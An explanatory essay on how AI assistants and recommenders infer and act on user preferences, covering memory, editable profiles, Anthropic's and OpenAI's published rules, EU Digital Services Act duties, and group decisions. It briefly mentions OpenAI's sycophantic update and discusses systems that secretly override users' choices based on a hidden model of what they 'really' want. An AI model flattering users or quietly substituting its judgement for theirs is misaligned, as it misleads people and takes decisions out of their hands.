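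Life events are a natural time to check whether preferences have changed. In Li and colleagues' surveys, even a preference that someone expected an event to affect had only about an 8% chance of being part of a large change. At that rate, a question is worthwhile only if acting on an outdated preference would be more than about 12 times as bad for the user as being asked. A new parent's assistant should probably check before booking the usual climbing holiday, but not before suggesting the usual podcast.

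An AI agent that keeps everything it stores can perform worse than one with no memory. *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (Bronsdon, 2026) describes a test in which the facts changed after an agent had stored them. An agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21, while one with no memory scored 0.31.

Profiles that users can read and edit help most when the system has drawn a wrong conclusion about something the user already understands. They would work better if they showed the evidence as well as the conclusion. The wheelchair user might not notice what is wrong with "Prefers eating at home", which sounds like a fact about her, but she would be more likely to supply the reason if she read "Ordered takeaway on 30 Fridays, reason unknown". A profile could also record where a preference applies, so that someone who likes jokes in messages to friends doesn't get them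 in a letter to the tax office.

Unexpressed preferences need a different approach, because users can't correct a preference the system hasn't recorded. A service can reserve a share of its suggestions for unfamiliar things, such as one song in twenty, and let each listener raise or lower that share. This gives people a chance to discover what they like. The man might hear a choir this way, but a random restaurant with steps at the door wouldn't help the wheelchair user.

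When a system can't learn what a user needs, the best design may be a default that helps without that knowledge. A food app could show step-free access beside every restaurant, as it shows opening hours. Suppose the extra line takes each reader half a second to read, and one reader in fifty would otherwise spend a minute finding out. For every fifty readers, the line takes 25 seconds in total and saves 60. People with a disability also don't have to disclose it, and the line helps a man planning dinner with a grandmother who can't climb steps. But an app can't add a line for every need, so someone still has to decide which needs are common or serious enough to include.

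### What developers tell their assistants

AI companies have published rules for what assistants should do when what users ask for conflicts with what is good for them. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), written mainly by Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith, tells the company's assistant, Claude, to consider a user's immediate desires, deeper goals, unstated standards, autonomy and wellbeing. If a programmer wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude thinks is unwise, Claude can object but should respect the decision and try to fix it that way.

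Wellbeing includes the user's long-term flourishing. The constitution says Claude shouldn't encourage people to rely on it when this isn't in their interest, but accepts reliance that they "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if she has said she wants to improve. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. Askell and Carlsmith also warn against moralising, assuming too much about what users "really" want, and asking more questions than a simple task needs.

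The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* said that personalisation should never override any principle stronger than a guideline, the document's term for a weak default. A year later, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. A new subsection explains how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the advice as using a person's history to adjust the answer without overgeneralising or overriding the details of the request.

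According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, a model that aims only for immediate approval fails people in situations they didn't anticipate, but one that "privately decides" what someone really wants replaces their judgement with its own. For example, if a user might later regret sending an angry email, the model can point this out and help them think it over, but it shouldn't act as if they have already made the decision it predicts.

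In a case like the angry email, both companies' rules would probably lead the model to raise the concern and then respect the answer. The rules differ mostly in emphasis. Anthropic asks its model to give weight to a person's long-term flourishing when deciding how to help, while OpenAI puts more stress on helping people reflect for themselves.

Both approaches still require a guess about what someone would want after thinking it over. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's document have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Written rules also don't guarantee good behaviour, as OpenAI's sycophantic update showed, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to its constitution.

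### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act relies less on a company's judgement than on giving users information and choice. Article 27 requires online platforms, except small ones, to explain in plain language the main criteria their recommenders use, why some matter more than others, and any options users have to change those criteria. If a platform offers several ways of ranking content, users must be able to switch between them at any time, directly from the feed.

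Unlike Article 27, Article 38 requires some services to offer a choice. It applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For each recommender, they must provide at least one option that doesn't use profiling, such as a feed that shows the newest posts first. EU law defines profiling as automatically processing personal data to evaluate things such as someone's interests or behaviour.

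Dutch users gained the most from these articles through a case that the digital rights group Bits of Freedom brought against Meta. Facebook and Instagram already had feeds without profiling, but these feeds were hard to find, and the apps returned to the profiled feed when people closed the app or moved to another section. In October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to make the option easy to find and to preserve the user's choice, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day it failed to comply, up to €5 million.

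The ruling also matters for what a company can learn. If an app keeps switching people back to the profiled feed, its records will show that most of them use it, and an analyst could easily mistake this for a preference.

The European Commission has put more effort into other parts of the Act. Its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the law, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the app's highly personalised recommender. That case relies on a duty to assess and reduce risks, which requires more than offering users an alternative.

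An option without profiling protects people from wrong inferences, but it doesn't identify what they would like. Both articles concern recommender systems, so they don't clearly cover what an assistant remembers and uses in conversation.

### Decisions that belong to a group

A student may want her whole campus to give up TikTok but be worse off than she is now if she quit alone. No personal setting can give her what she wants, and the best advice an assistant could give her would be to keep using the app.

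An app could help by collecting conditional promises. Suppose 20 students in a class of 30 each say they will leave if at least 19 others do. All 20 can then leave together, even though none would leave alone. The promises would also reveal a preference that years of individual use would never show.

The other ten students haven't agreed to anything, though, and they would lose most of their audience. A decision that binds them too needs a rule for combining people's preferences, and different rules can lead to different decisions. In Bursztyn and colleagues' study, 46% of Instagram users preferred to switch the app off across their campus, so a majority vote would have kept it. But users valued its presence at −$6 on average, so adding up the dollar amounts would have favoured switching it off. More data about the students can't settle whether to count people or dollars, so someone has to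 decide.

With three options, voting can fail to produce a stable answer. Suppose one student ranks "no change" first, "time limits" second and "ban" last. Another ranks them time limits, ban, no change, and a third ranks them ban, no change, time limits. Two of the three prefer no change to time limits, two prefer time limits to a ban, and two prefer a ban to no change, so if they vote on two options at a time, the winner depends on the order of the votes.

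In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* argues from this that combining different people's preferences is never neutral, though it acknowledges that the theorem doesn't apply directly to how developers train models. The paper treats this lack of neutrality as a reason to personalise. Personalising works for the length of an answer, which can differ from one person to the next, but not for whether a campus has TikTok, which is the same for everyone there.

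*The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) points out that the effects of personalisation on individuals can also add up to collective problems. If millions of assistants each reinforce what their users already believe, society may become more polarised even if every user is happy with their own assistant. The paper therefore treats the limits of personalisation as a question about who gets to decide, and proposes several levels of governance according to risk.

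A collective decision also needs enough people to follow it. When Australia's Parliament banned social media accounts for under-16s, too few of them followed the ban. They hadn't made the decision themselves, and most of their friends were still online.

### Does looking past behaviour override the user?

Critics can object that when a system discounts users' behaviour, its designers replace the users' judgement with their own. Suppose a company decides that a woman's midnight clicks on celebrity gossip don't reflect what she really wants, and shows her documentaries instead. She knows far more about her life than the company does, and the company has its own interests. The company's theory may also be impossible to refute, because if she skips the documentaries, the company can attribute that to temptation too.

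Defenders can reply that following her clicks also involves a judgement. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that an observer can learn nothing about what someone wants from their behaviour without making assumptions. A feed that learns mostly from midnight clicks favours what she wants at midnight over what she wants in the afternoon, and the company chose the autoplay that helped produce those clicks.

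A critic can accept all this and still object that a hidden model of what the woman would want on reflection is much harder for her to correct than a feed that follows her clicks. If she clicks on gossip, she knows roughly what will happen, and she can change her feed by clicking on something else, but she may not know that the hidden model exists.

This is a strong argument against secretly overruling people, but a weaker one against asking them a question or adding a documentary to the list, since the woman can ignore the documentary and watch the gossip. But questions can become pressure. An assistant that asks "Are you sure?" every night is nagging, and even a single warning reflects the assistant's choice of which consequences to mention. The assistant should tell her why it is asking, accept her answer, and let her turn the questions off.

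The hardest cases are when people ask a system to overrule their later requests. A man who is trying to stop gambling tells his assistant to block betting sites for a month. After a bad day two weeks later, he tells it to unblock them. A defender of the block would say he chose it himself. A critic would say he is an adult who has changed his mind, and the assistant can't tell from one message whether this is a lapse or a considered choice.

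A delay that the user agreed to in advance would give some weight to both his earlier request to block the sites and his later request to unblock them. Suppose the assistant waits 24 hours before unblocking the sites, and nine out of ten lapses pass within that time. The delay would prevent most of the lapses, and if he had really changed his mind, he would have to wait a day. But it would still bind him on a day when he no longer agreed to it.
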